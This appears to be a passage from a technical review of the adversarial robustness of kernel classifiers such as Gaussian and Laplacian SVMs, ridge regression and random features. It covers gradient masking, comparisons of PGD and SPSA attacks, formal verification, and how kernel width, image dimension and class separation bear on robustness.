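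At a distance of 2/√γ, the Gaussian similarity is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The predictor therefore roughly measures whether support vectors of one class are close enough to affect the gradient near support vectors of the other. This is reasonable for predicting whether a gradient attack will find the boundary, but it doesn't measure how far away the boundary is. In the two-pixel example, raising γ from 1 to 100 would change the predictor from 100% to 0% without moving the boundary.

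### Robustness or masking?

The success rates in the table don't measure robustness, because the 30-step cap was the only limit on how much the attack could change an image. Han and Rubinstein scaled each step so that the pixel with the largest gradient moved by at least 5√t grey levels at step t. Over 30 steps this adds up to about 560 levels, more than twice the full grey scale. An attack with that much freedom could redraw a 1 as a 2, so a success rate of 1.5% mostly shows that the search went wrong. Because the steps were scaled, small gradients are an unlikely cause unless they rounded to zero. It is more likely that the gradients pointed in misleading directions.

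When some of the attacks were repeated with a limit of 0.3 per pixel and 39.2 in total, success against the digit 1 still dropped, from 99.5% at γ = 0.01 to 30.4% at γ = 0.1. Under these limits, an attack could fail because the image is robust, so these runs alone don't settle whether gradient masking caused the drop.

The best evidence comes from a second attack in the same paper, on ten-class SVMs. An ordinary gradient attack lowers the score fᵢ of the current class, which may also lower the score fⱼ of the runner-up without changing their order. The gradient-quotient attack lowers the ratio fᵢ/fⱼ instead. If each score is the similarity to a single training image, the logarithm of this ratio is

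log(fᵢ/fⱼ) = γ(‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Its gradient is 2γ(xᵢ − xⱼ), so the attack moves in the direction from xᵢ to xⱼ however narrow the kernel is. In the two-pixel example, if the positive and negative similarities are used as the two scores, the attack would raise the first pixel and cross the boundary.

On MNIST with γ = 0.5, the ordinary attack succeeded on about 24% of images. The quotient attack succeeded on 100%, both there and at every other γ tested from 0.01 to 10. At γ = 0.5, its average total change was about 18, or 0.023 per pixel. Linear SVMs needed about 20 under the same attack, so the narrow-kernel SVM was no harder to fool than a linear one and had only appeared robust because of gradient masking.

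The quotient attack needs both scores to be positive. On USPS, where the runner-up's score was always negative, it succeeded on only 71.2% of images, though the ordinary attack succeeded on just 38.2%. The quotient attack also doesn't work with two classes, because one score is then the negative of the other and their ratio never changes. The results for pairs of digits therefore haven't been tested with this attack.

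A two-class version of the attack should be possible. It would sum the similarities with positive weights and those with negative weights separately, add the magnitude of b to the total that matches its sign, and follow the gradient of the log of the ratio of the two totals. If this attack succeeded on most of the narrow-kernel SVMs, gradient masking would explain the pairwise results too.

### PGD against SPSA

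Yadav and colleagues checked for masking with the output-only attack SPSA, which repeats these steps:

1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for each pixel.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α in its chosen direction, and compute the loss.
3. Do the same in the opposite directions.
4. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2α and multiply by the chosen signs to get a rough gradient estimate.
5. Average the estimates from 16 random choices (32 for logistic regression), then take a step as in PGD.

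An attacker with access to the gradient should do at least as well as one who has to estimate it. If SPSA succeeds more often than PGD, the gradient is probably misleading. The table gives accuracy on KMNIST under each attack, in percent:

| Classifier | PGD, 20/255 | SPSA, 20/255 | PGD, 40/255 | SPSA, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian random features | 81.1 | 8.6 | 71.2 | 8.1 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 69.5 | 83.4 | 13.5 | 61.4 |
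| Laplacian logistic regression | 62.6 | 76.6 | 12.5 | 42.7 |
| Laplacian SVM | 60.4 | 83.7 | 11.4 | 69.2 |
| Gaussian SVM | 49.5 | 83.4 | 3.9 | 58.9 |

The random feature classifier approximates the Laplacian kernel with 50,000 random features. At 40/255, its accuracy under PGD is far above that of the exact kernel classifiers in the table, but SPSA shows that its robust accuracy is at most 8.1%, below the trivial accuracy of 10%. Even at 1/255, SPSA reduced its accuracy to 77.1%, compared with 87.2% for PGD.

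Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the random features. These are waves with random frequencies, and approximating the Laplacian kernel's sharp peak requires a few extremely high frequencies. A high-frequency wave can have a steep slope while barely changing the score, so it can dominate the gradient without pointing toward the decision boundary. SPSA compares scores at points a short distance apart, which probably averages out the highest-frequency waves. A random feature approximation to the Gaussian kernel has fewer very high frequencies, and PGD was more effective than SPSA against it.

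For the exact kernel classifiers, PGD was the stronger attack throughout, often by a wide margin. This is evidence against the kind of masking found in the random feature classifier, but it doesn't rule out masking in general, for two reasons.

First, SPSA is a weak attack when it uses only 16 random directions. In 784 dimensions, a gradient estimate averaged over 16 directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, where 1 would be a perfect match. PGD can therefore still beat SPSA even if masking has weakened it considerably.

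Second, SPSA samples only the immediate surroundings of an image. Yadav and colleagues capped α at 0.001, which moves a 28 × 28 image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.028. With σ = 2, the kernel width is 4, more than 140 times as large. On such a smooth function, SPSA estimates roughly the same slope as the gradient, with more noise. If the gradient points away from the nearest boundary, as in the two-pixel example, SPSA will usually move the image away from it too.

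This matters for the best Gaussian results. The robustly trained ten-class logistic regression uses σ = 2, or γ = 0.125, and Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack already failed on most MNIST threes and fours at that value. Three of the four length scales that Yadav and colleagues tried for ordinary logistic regression are at least as narrow. Their 100-step PGD attack is stronger in some ways, but it relies on the same kind of gradient. The exact Laplacian classifiers are probably less exposed because their similarities fall off much more slowly with distance.

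The published SPSA results for ordinarily trained Gaussian logistic regression omit KMNIST, where it scored 73.4% under PGD. That score doesn't rule out gradient masking, because the masked random feature classifier scored 71.2% under PGD on the same images at the same budget. SPSA was, however, weaker than PGD against the robustly trained version on KMNIST, leaving accuracy at 85.2% at 20/255 compared with 82.4% under PGD.

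On FashionMNIST at 8/255, PGD lowered the Gaussian SVM's accuracy by 39.0 points and SPSA lowered it by 12.4. For Gaussian logistic regression, the drops were 14.7 and 8.4 points, a smaller gap. PGD may work less well on logistic regression, or the gap may be smaller because of the 32 random choices instead of 16. Running both attacks with the same number of choices would help distinguish these explanations.

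### Older warning signs

Neural network researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One cause they identified was numerical instability, which includes the rounding to zero that a narrow kernel can cause.

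They listed five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradient work better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the change doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

The Laplacian random features show the second sign, and the first experiments of Han and Rubinstein come close to showing the third. Laplacian logistic regression on FashionMNIST mildly shows the last sign. As the perturbation size rose from 32/255 to 55/255, its accuracy under PGD fell only from 33.8% to 26.0%, while the Laplacian SVM's fell from 12.7% to 0.3%. PGD's lead over SPSA on the logistic regression also shrank, from 11.2 points to 4.4.

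A flat accuracy curve can occur without gradient masking, since a classifier may really be hard to move off certain labels. Attacking at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 takes little compute and helps distinguish the two cases, because no classifier can beat guessing at that budget. On ten balanced classes, any accuracy above 10% must then come from attacks that failed to find existing adversarial examples. The 2026 study did not test a budget this large; its largest was 55/255, or about 0.22.

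### Attacks that don't follow the classifier's gradient

One alternative is a transferred attack, which finds a perturbation on one classifier and tries it on another without using the second classifier's gradient. Han and Rubinstein trained five Gaussian SVMs with γ = 0.5 on separate sets of MNIST digits and used the quotient attack on each to fool the other four. Between 65% and 72% of these attacks worked, compared with about 24% for an ordinary gradient attack aimed directly at such an SVM. The comparison isn't exact, because the transferred attacks kept changing the image after fooling the first classifier. For the Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, a natural classifier to transfer from would be one with a much wider kernel, whose gradient carries information about more distant images.

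Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. A simple version takes an image of another class and bisects the line between it and the original to find where the label changes. In the two-pixel example, the line from (0.25, 0.5) to the negative training image crosses the boundary at about (0.5, 0.33). The largest pixel change is 0.25, within the budget of 0.3. The search works equally well at γ = 1 and γ = 100, as long as the similarities don't round to zero. On real images, the first crossing is usually far from the original, so the attack must then search along the boundary for a closer point, which can take thousands of predictions.

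Running more attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. A guarantee needs a lower bound, and misleading gradients can make estimates of that wrong too. Goodfellow's paper examines CLEVER, which samples gradients near an image to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool the classifier. If a classifier first rounds its inputs to a fixed set of levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then gives a high robustness estimate, even if the classifier is as fragile as before. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee avoids this problem only if the largest gradient difference in the neighbourhood is bounded mathematically, not estimated from samples.

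### Verifying support vector machines

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, developed SAVer, a verification tool for SVMs. It doesn't search for an attack, so gradient masking can't fool it. For a Gaussian kernel, its simplest method works as follows:

1. Represent all permitted versions of the image as a range of values for each pixel.
2. For each support vector, calculate a range that must contain its squared distance from the image.
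3. Convert this to a range of similarities.
4. Multiply by the weights and add everything up to get a range for the score.

In the two-pixel example with γ = 1, a budget of 0.05 gives a score between 0.08 and 0.25, which proves robustness because the whole range is positive. A budget of 0.1 gives a range from −0.02 to 0.33, which is inconclusive, even though no change smaller than 0.25 per pixel can cross the boundary.

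The range is too wide because the calculation treats each support vector separately. At a budget of 0.1, it sets the second pixel to 0.6 to get as far as possible from the positive training image and to 0.4 to get as close as possible to the negative one, although no single image can have both values.

SAVer eases this problem by using reduced affine forms, which track how each pixel affects the whole sum and collect the errors from nonlinear steps in one extra term. In an example by Ranzato and Zanella with four support vectors and a polynomial kernel, simple ranges put the score between −9.2 and 12.7. Reduced affine forms narrowed this to between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the score stays positive.

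Their method can be exact for two-class linear SVMs but not in general for Gaussian ones. Ten classes add further uncertainty because the SVM combines the votes of 45 two-class classifiers. Even if the method identifies exactly which votes an attacker can change, it may not establish which ones can change together.

Ranzato and Zanella tested linear, polynomial and Gaussian SVMs on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On MNIST, they could prove robustness for a high share of test digits, significantly higher than DeepPoly, a similar tool, could prove for neural networks. This result doesn't rely on an attack, and it supports the view that some SVMs are robust to small changes. It is weaker evidence that SVMs are more robust than neural networks, since the difference may partly reflect how tight the two tools' bounds are.

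The same calculation would work for Gaussian logistic regression, because it computes its scores from the same kind of weighted sum. It would be harder in practice, because the sum isn't limited to support vectors. For KMNIST, the sum would have 60,000 terms per class, each making the computed range somewhat wider. At 40/255, the result might well be inconclusive for most images. It would be better to start with smaller budgets, where a proof would give a lower bound for the PGD scores.

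## How kernel width and image dimension shape the decision boundary

The distance from an image to the decision boundary determines how much an attacker must change the image to change its predicted label. For a Gaussian kernel classifier, the boundary's position depends heavily on the kernel width. The number of pixels also matters, because an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once.

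### Why small pixel changes add up

An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows a Euclidean change of up to ε√d, where √d is 28 for MNIST and 55.4 for CIFAR-10. For example, consider a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b on MNIST, where every entry of w is +1/28 or −1/28. Since w has length 1, the size of f(x) is the distance from x to the boundary. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker who picks the harmful direction for each pixel lowers the score by 784 × (8/255) / 28 = 0.88. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.03. For the equivalent classifier on CIFAR-10, the attacker lowers the score by 1.74, while random changes still typically move it by 0.03.

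The attacker gains the full factor of √d only when the weights are spread evenly across the pixels. If the weights are all on k pixels, the factor is √k.

Two images are typically about 10.2 apart on MNIST and 19.6 apart on CIFAR-10. Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves an image roughly 9% of that distance on either dataset. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel allows a move of 8.4, or 82% of the distance. In practice the attacker can move the image somewhat less, because about four-fifths of the pixels in a digit are black and can't get darker. If the attack would otherwise darken half of those, the move shrinks to about 6.5.

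Higher image dimension makes a classifier more fragile when it relies on a pattern spread thinly over many pixels, because an attacker can cancel the pattern with tiny changes to those pixels. Adding pixels doesn't always have this effect. For example, copying every pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles ε√d, but it also doubles the distance between any two images.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* directly tests the √d factor. It compares the smallest change that fools a linear classifier with the largest random change that alters the label in at most 1% of directions. Under the paper's theorem, the random change should be 8.6 to 19 times as large as the smallest one for images the size of MNIST digits, and 17 to 38 times as large for CIFAR-10. The measured ratios were roughly 12 and 24.

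### Wide kernels

When γ‖x − z‖² is small, the Taylor expansion of the Gaussian kernel starts with

exp(−γ‖x − z‖²) ≈ 1 − γ‖x − z‖²

Putting this into the score gives

f(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ αᵢ (1 − γ‖x‖² + 2γ x·xᵢ − γ‖xᵢ‖²)

In a support vector machine with a constant term b, training forces the weights αᵢ to add up to zero. The ‖x‖² term then cancels, leaving a constant plus 2γ(Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ)·x, which is a linear classifier.

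The next term of the expansion, γ²‖x − z‖⁴/2, adds products of pixel values. This term is small, but a classifier with little penalty on its norm can amplify it with very large weights. A quadratic function of 784 pixels has 308,505 coefficients, normally more than enough to fit 60,000 labels. So a wide kernel should act like a linear classifier when the penalty is strong, and more like a low-degree polynomial when it is weak.

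The largest length scale that Yadav and colleagues tried in their main search was σ = 6 (γ = 0.014). Even this kernel is too narrow for the expansion to be accurate. At the average squared distance between MNIST digits, about 105, the expansion gives a similarity of −0.46, while the true value is 0.23.

But we can expand around the average squared distance instead of zero. The accuracy of the linear approximation then depends on how far the squared distances vary from that average, which on MNIST is very roughly 25 in either direction. Multiplying this by γ gives about 0.35 at σ = 6, which is small enough for the approximation to work fairly well, and about 3 at σ = 2, where it fails.

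El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, turned this idea into a theorem. It assumes that

- the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in proportion,
- each example is a linear mixture of independent random numbers without extremely heavy tails,
- no direction has a variance that grows with d, and
- the kernel is a fixed smooth function of ‖x − z‖²/d, so its width grows like √d.

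The squared distances between examples then become nearly equal. The table of similarities K approaches that of a linear kernel plus a constant v on the diagonal, apart from corrections that depend only on each example's own length. The constant arises because every example has similarity 1 to itself, which is more than the linear pattern would give. It has the same effect as λ in kernel ridge regression, so the kernel has a built-in penalty. For σ = 6 and MNIST's average distance, the formula gives v of about 0.43.

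MNIST doesn't meet these conditions well. Ten directions out of 784 account for nearly half of its variance, and it has 76 training images for every pixel. So the theorem makes near-linear behaviour plausible for wide kernels on digits but doesn't prove it.

A nearly linear classifier has the same weakness as a linear one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness* proves that, with balanced classes and b = 0, images' average distance to a linear boundary is at most half the distance between the class means, plus a term that accounts for the classifier's errors. Images within a class vary so much that the means are often close together, even when individual images from the two classes are far apart.

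The same paper has a toy problem in which each image contains a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. The best linear classifier and a quadratic classifier both classify every clean image correctly, but the linear one has to rely on brightness. For 2 × 2 images with a brightness shift of 0.05 up or down, a change of length 0.1 fools it. The quadratic classifier can compute (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), which depends on the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.71.

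### Narrow kernels

As the kernel narrows, the nearest training images dominate the score. Suppose two training images have weights of equal size and lie at distances 5 and 6 from a test image. The table gives the nearer image's influence divided by the farther one's.

| σ | Gaussian | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 245 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 7.4 |

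At σ = 6, both kernel classifiers roughly average over many training images. At σ = 1, the Gaussian classifier is almost a nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns the label of the closest training image, while the Laplacian classifier still combines the labels of several images.

Clean accuracy should then approach that of the nearest-neighbour rule, which gets about 97% of MNIST digits right but well under half of CIFAR-10 images. Its robustness depends on how much closer an image is to its own class than to any other. If the nearest training image of the right class is at distance 5 and the nearest of another class at 7, the attacker must move the image by at least half the difference, or 1. On a 28 × 28 image, no ℓ∞ budget below about 9/255 allows that. (The feature-space guarantee, which shrinks like 1/√n, misses this protection.)

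Far from all training images, the similarities vanish and the constant b alone decides the label. With 6,000 training images in one class and 5,500 in the other, a support vector machine with a very narrow kernel has a b of about 0.04 in favour of the larger class. If a test image from the smaller class is at distance 5 from its nearest neighbour, their Gaussian similarity is about 0.04 at σ = 2. With a narrower kernel the similarity is far lower, and the classifier mislabels the image even without an attack. It assigns the smaller class only to small regions around that class's training images and the larger class everywhere else.

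In the narrow-kernel limit, the classifier can have good robustness or near-trivial clean accuracy, depending on b and on how closely the training images surround the test images.

### Support vector machines at two widths

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness* compares five support vector machines, including two with Gaussian kernels. The MNIST task was to tell fours from fives, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test images. The CIFAR-10 task was to tell airplanes from automobiles, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. All images were scaled to length 1. Each distance below is the average length of the smallest change the attack found that altered the label.

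| Kernel | MNIST test error | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

An MNIST digit has a length of about 9.4 before scaling, so in ordinary pixel units the two Gaussian kernels have σ of about 9 and 3 (assuming the usual form with 2σ² in the exponent). The wider kernel should be near the wide limit. On MNIST, its error and distance are close to those of the degree-2 polynomial and clearly better than those of the linear classifier. This fits the low-degree version of the prediction better than the linear version.

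The narrower kernel does best on both measures. The average distance from a training digit to the nearest one of the other class is 0.72, so under a nearest-neighbour rule the boundary would be at least half that distance away, at 0.36. The measured 0.32 is close to that. However, the paper's distances are for training images, on which a narrow kernel performs best. The 0.32 may also be too high because the attack followed gradients, and Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack failed on many digits at this width.

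On CIFAR-10, the same σ² = 0.1 gives a distance of only 0.06, far below the nearest-neighbour figure of about 0.2. The scaled photographs are closer together than the MNIST images, with the nearest image of the other class 0.39 away on average. The Gaussian similarity at that distance is 0.47, compared with 0.07 at the corresponding distance on MNIST, so the kernel is still wide relative to the distances between these photographs.

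The paper attributes fragility to classifiers being too inflexible for the task. Its MNIST results fit this explanation, but on CIFAR-10 the quadratic classifier was more accurate than the linear one and slightly less robust. The 2026 FashionMNIST results fit the explanation even less well, since WideResNet, surely the most flexible classifier tested, failed at the smallest attack budgets.

### Width and smoothness in the 2026 study

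Yadav and colleagues varied the length scale of kernel ridge regression while holding λ fixed, and attacked each classifier with PGD. Shorter length scales made Laplacian classifiers more robust, mainly at larger attack budgets, but could reduce clean accuracy. The Gaussian results depended more on the image set and were too irregular to support the paper's summary claim that the gain holds for kernels in general.

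The kernels differ about as the two limits would suggest. Shortening σ shifts a Laplacian classifier gradually from a broad average towards its nearest neighbours. A Gaussian classifier makes the same shift between about σ = 4 and σ = 1, and at slightly smaller σ the similarities disappear. In single precision at σ = 0.25, the Gaussian similarity rounds to zero for any image more than about 3.6 away, so a test image with no closer neighbour would get ten scores of zero. Three of the eight length scales in the study's main search are 0.25 or shorter.

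The researchers also varied smoothness, using the Matérn family of kernels. A parameter ν controls how smooth the kernel is at its peak. Setting ν = 0.5 gives the Laplacian kernel, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν goes to infinity. They tested these two and the kernels with ν = 1.5 and 2.5, with the same σ and λ for all four, chosen to give close to the best clean accuracy. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST. On FashionMNIST, the four were similarly robust, with no clear order.

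That last result is hard to explain by smoothness alone, because the Laplacian SVM was 18 points more robust than the Gaussian SVM on FashionMNIST at 8/255. The two SVMs were tuned separately, which probably explains some of that gap, and they used a different loss from the smoothness experiment. Changing ν at a fixed σ also changes the kernel's tail, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the peak. At σ = 2 and a distance of 10.2, the Laplacian similarity is about 3,000 times the Gaussian similarity.

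### The ridge penalty and fitting noise

Yadav and colleagues found that small and moderate values of the penalty λ made little difference in kernel ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel. Much larger values helped against large perturbations on the three greyscale datasets but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. On SVHN, they gave no consistent benefit.

The built-in penalty from El Karoui's theorem may explain this, although the study doesn't suggest it. For a Laplacian kernel with σ = 6, the formula gives v ≈ 0.66 on MNIST, and v is closer to 1 for shorter length scales, so adding λ = 0.01 changes almost nothing. When λ is very large, the solution of (K + λI)α = Y approaches α = Y/λ, which gives every training image a weight of the same size. The classifier becomes a plain average of similarities, which is less accurate but doesn't depend on a precise balance of positive and negative weights.

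A small λ did no harm, which may seem surprising because it lets the classifier fit its training labels almost exactly, including the wrong ones. Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that exact fitting damages robustness when the labels are noisy. They assume that the true function is smooth to a specified degree and that the inputs are spread over the whole cube [0, 1]ᵈ, with a density bounded above and below. The best possible estimator has a worst-case error that depends on the attack radius r and the sample size n. An estimator that fits every label exactly has an additional error equal to the largest squared noise among the training points within r of the input, averaged over inputs.

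An estimator that fits the training data exactly must reproduce the noise at every training point, so an attacker only has to move the input to the noisiest point within reach. More training data puts more points within reach and can therefore make the attack more damaging, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. If the estimator may miss each label by up to δ, it only has to reproduce the noise beyond δ.

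Images are far from evenly spread over the cube. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, an attacker can almost never turn a test digit into a training digit, because some pixel nearly always differs by more than 0.3, so the additional error is close to zero. A wrong label can still cause errors further away, since the kernel spreads its influence over the kernel width, but the theorem doesn't measure this effect. The theorem is therefore compatible with the observation by Yadav and colleagues that ridge regression can nearly fit its training data and still be fairly robust.

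### Do more random features help?

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that having more random features than training examples can hurt robustness.

The study covers regression on Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, where the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The features are ReLU functions, which are zero for negative values and linear for positive ones, shifted to have mean zero. The model is trained against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. The number of features N, the number of examples n and the dimension d all grow in proportion.

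In this setting they derived an exact formula for the limiting error under attack. Without an attacker, the error is lowest with infinitely many features, but under attack the best number of features is often finite and sometimes smaller than n. In their plots for n/d = 3 and budgets of 1 or more, the robustly trained model does worse than always predicting zero, regardless of the number of features. A budget of 1 is demanding because a perturbation of that length can shift the true target by one standard deviation of its signal.

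Yadav and colleagues found the opposite for Gaussian random features on images. Clean and robust accuracy both rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10,000 to 60,000, with both the square and cross-entropy losses and under both PGD and SPSA attacks. Laplacian features were less consistent, and their robust accuracy varied erratically with the square loss. Based on their results, the researchers question whether the earlier theory holds in practice, and suggest that it is too pessimistic because it assumes equal variance in every direction.

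That assumption is certainly wrong for images. But the two studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. Hassani and Javanmard analysed models trained against an attacker, while the 2026 study trained its random feature classifiers without one. With 60,000 training images, the ten-class experiments stop at N/n = 1, just where overparametrisation begins. The theory can't be dismissed on that ground alone, because more features hurt over the whole range plotted in one of its cases, where n/d = 100 and the budget is 0.1. MNIST-sized data has an n/d of about 76. Repeating the image experiment with robust training and several hundred thousand features would be a fairer test.

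More random features should also help at first, because they reduce the error in the approximate similarity of two images. With N features, that error is about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 features and 0.004 for 60,000. At σ = 2, the true Gaussian similarity of two typical digits is about 0.000002, far below either error. So images that should have almost no influence on each other get small random similarities, and thousands of these add ripples to the score that an attacker can exploit.

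### Laws of robustness

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, ask whether enough parameters can make a model robust without robust training. They measure sensitivity, the length of the input times the length of the gradient. If an attacker changes an image by a fraction δ of its length, the score changes by at most about δ times the sensitivity.

Under Bubeck and Sellke's earlier universal law of robustness, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs must have a sensitivity of at least about √(nd/p). Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes at least about nd parameters, or 47 million for MNIST, and even that many may not be enough.

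For random features, Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), where n is the number of training examples, no matter how many features there are. Their proof requires noisy labels and centred inputs of equal length, and smooth functions of those inputs must stay close to their averages. It also requires many more features than training examples or input dimensions, a feature function whose average slope isn't zero, and an n much smaller than d^1.5, where d is the input dimension.

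Preprocessing can centre and rescale images, but MNIST fails the last condition because it has 60,000 training images and d^1.5 is only about 22,000. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and d^1.5 is about 170,000, but it also fails once we include the exact condition's factor of log³n, which is over 1,000. The growth is also slow, since going from 1,600 training images to 60,000 raises n^(1/6) by a factor of only 1.8. "Not robust" here describes a trend as the data grow, and it doesn't give a budget at which a particular classifier fails.

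The theorem also covers only a limited range of kernel widths. Its random weights are scaled so that, with cosine-type features, they would correspond to a Gaussian kernel with σ about equal to the norm of an image vector, or about 9 on MNIST. This is wider than any kernel in the main 2026 search.

Kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel can do better. Bombari and colleagues proved that with an even activation function, one that gives x and −x the same output, the sensitivity of a two-layer model matches the universal law up to a logarithmic factor. The model is then robust if it has sufficiently more neurons than training examples. But the proof also limits the number of neurons to at most a constant multiple of d, the number of pixels, so in practice it requires fewer training images than pixels. MNIST has 76 times as many training images as pixels.

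The experiments used two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 400 and 1,600 training examples. Sensitivity was much higher with the tanh activation than with x², an even function. For the tangent kernel on synthetic data, it was about ten times higher. As the model grew, sensitivity levelled off with tanh but kept falling with x². So the choice of features mattered on real images too, at least for small training sets. The paper doesn't report accuracy under attack.

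### Lazy training

A very wide network can learn a task while its weights barely move from their random starting values. Researchers call this lazy training, and it is the regime in which a network behaves like a kernel method. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that such networks are fragile. (This is a different Wang from the author of the thesis.)

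If the weights of each neuron in a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons stay within a constant times 1/√m of their starting values, one gradient step of length about 1/√d changes the predicted label with high probability. Here d is the input dimension, and inputs have length 1. A short step is enough because the network's score is of constant size, while its gradient with respect to the input has length about √d. The result holds for any such inputs and any training method that keeps the weights in this range, including robust training.

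For an MNIST digit, 1/√d of its length is 0.34, or about 3/255 per pixel if the change is spread evenly. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't imply that networks fail at exactly that perturbation size.

It also requires the width m to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). For d = 784, the lower bound is almost 9 million, and the exponential in the upper bound is about 140. Unless the constant is very large, no width satisfies both conditions until d reaches about 3 million.

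The experiments still match the theorem. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to tell zeros from ones, on MNIST digits shrunk to various sizes. All had a test error below 1%, and the perturbation needed to change their predictions shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. With robust training that kept the weights close to their initial values, robust accuracy fell to zero at perturbations slightly larger than 5/√d. For full-size digits, that is 18% of the image's L2 norm, or about 15/255 per pixel. When the weights could move further, robust training produced networks that withstood PGD completely at a perturbation of 0.2.

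This result does not apply directly to kernel classifiers, which have no random starting function. A lazily trained network is the sum of such a function and a correction learned from the data, and the proof relies on the random function's steep gradient. Bombari and colleagues remove the random function by starting their model with an output of exactly zero, which they note earlier work had shown to be necessary for robustness after lazy training.

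## Whether a robust kernel classifier exists and can be learned

A kernel classifier may be fragile because its kernel can't represent a robust function, because there are too few training images to identify one, or because training selects a fragile function that fits the clean images better. These causes need different remedies. Collecting more images won't help if the kernel is too limited, nor will a more flexible kernel help if training still selects a fragile function.

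### Class separation

If an attack can perturb two images with different labels into the same image, no classifier can be robust on both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked how often this happens by measuring the distance from every image to the closest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference at any one pixel. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

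| Image set | Training to training | Test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12/255 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three training images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. The permitted versions of differently labelled training images stay apart for budgets up to half the measured distance. The usual budgets of 0.3 (about 77/255) on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are well below that limit, so the exact robust loss can't collapse on these training sets at those budgets. The measurements don't cover FashionMNIST or KMNIST, where most of the 2026 results come from.

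Yang and colleagues also proved that separated classes have a robust classifier. For two classes at least 2r apart, the function is

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r

At a positive image, the first distance is at least 2r and the second is zero, so f is at least 1. Changing the image by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so f falls by at most ε/r and stays at or above 1 − ε/r, which is positive for any ε below r. The same argument works for negative images with the signs reversed.

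A Gaussian kernel can imitate this function because the kernel is universal: on any bounded set of images, weighted sums of its similarities can come as close as we like to any continuous function. A sum that is always within 1 − ε/r of f has the right sign on every permitted version of every image. The allowed error is 0.19 for MNIST at 0.3 and 0.70 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. So a Gaussian kernel can represent a function that is robust on all the training images at these budgets. (A linear kernel isn't universal, so the argument doesn't cover the linear SVMs in Wang's thesis.)

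### What the existence argument leaves out

Universality holds for every kernel width, but the norm of a given function depends heavily on the width. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale σ, a wave-shaped score that goes from +1 to −1 over a distance D along some line has a norm that grows roughly like exp(2.5(σ/D)²). This factor is about 2 when σ is half of D and about 20,000 when σ is twice D. Training penalises the norm, so with a wide kernel the robust function may exist but have too large a norm for training to select it.

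The approximation may also need kernel functions centred on images outside the training set, but an ordinary kernel classifier uses only those centred on its training images.

The largest gap concerns unseen images. The function f uses the distance to the whole class, including images nobody has collected. If we use only the training images, f becomes a nearest-neighbour rule. For a test image at distance s from its own class and t from the other, this rule guarantees robustness only up to (t − s)/2. The table gives a minimum for t but doesn't give s. On CIFAR-10, s is often larger than t, at least for Euclidean distance, since the nearest-neighbour rule classifies well under half of the test images correctly. A classifier can therefore misclassify most new images even if it is robust on every training image.

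Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe the collected images, not the distribution they came from. This matters for SVHN, where the 2024 study of counterfactual examples described altered images that are close to the originals but belong to other classes. A search through the training set can't find those images.

### What happens with unlimited data

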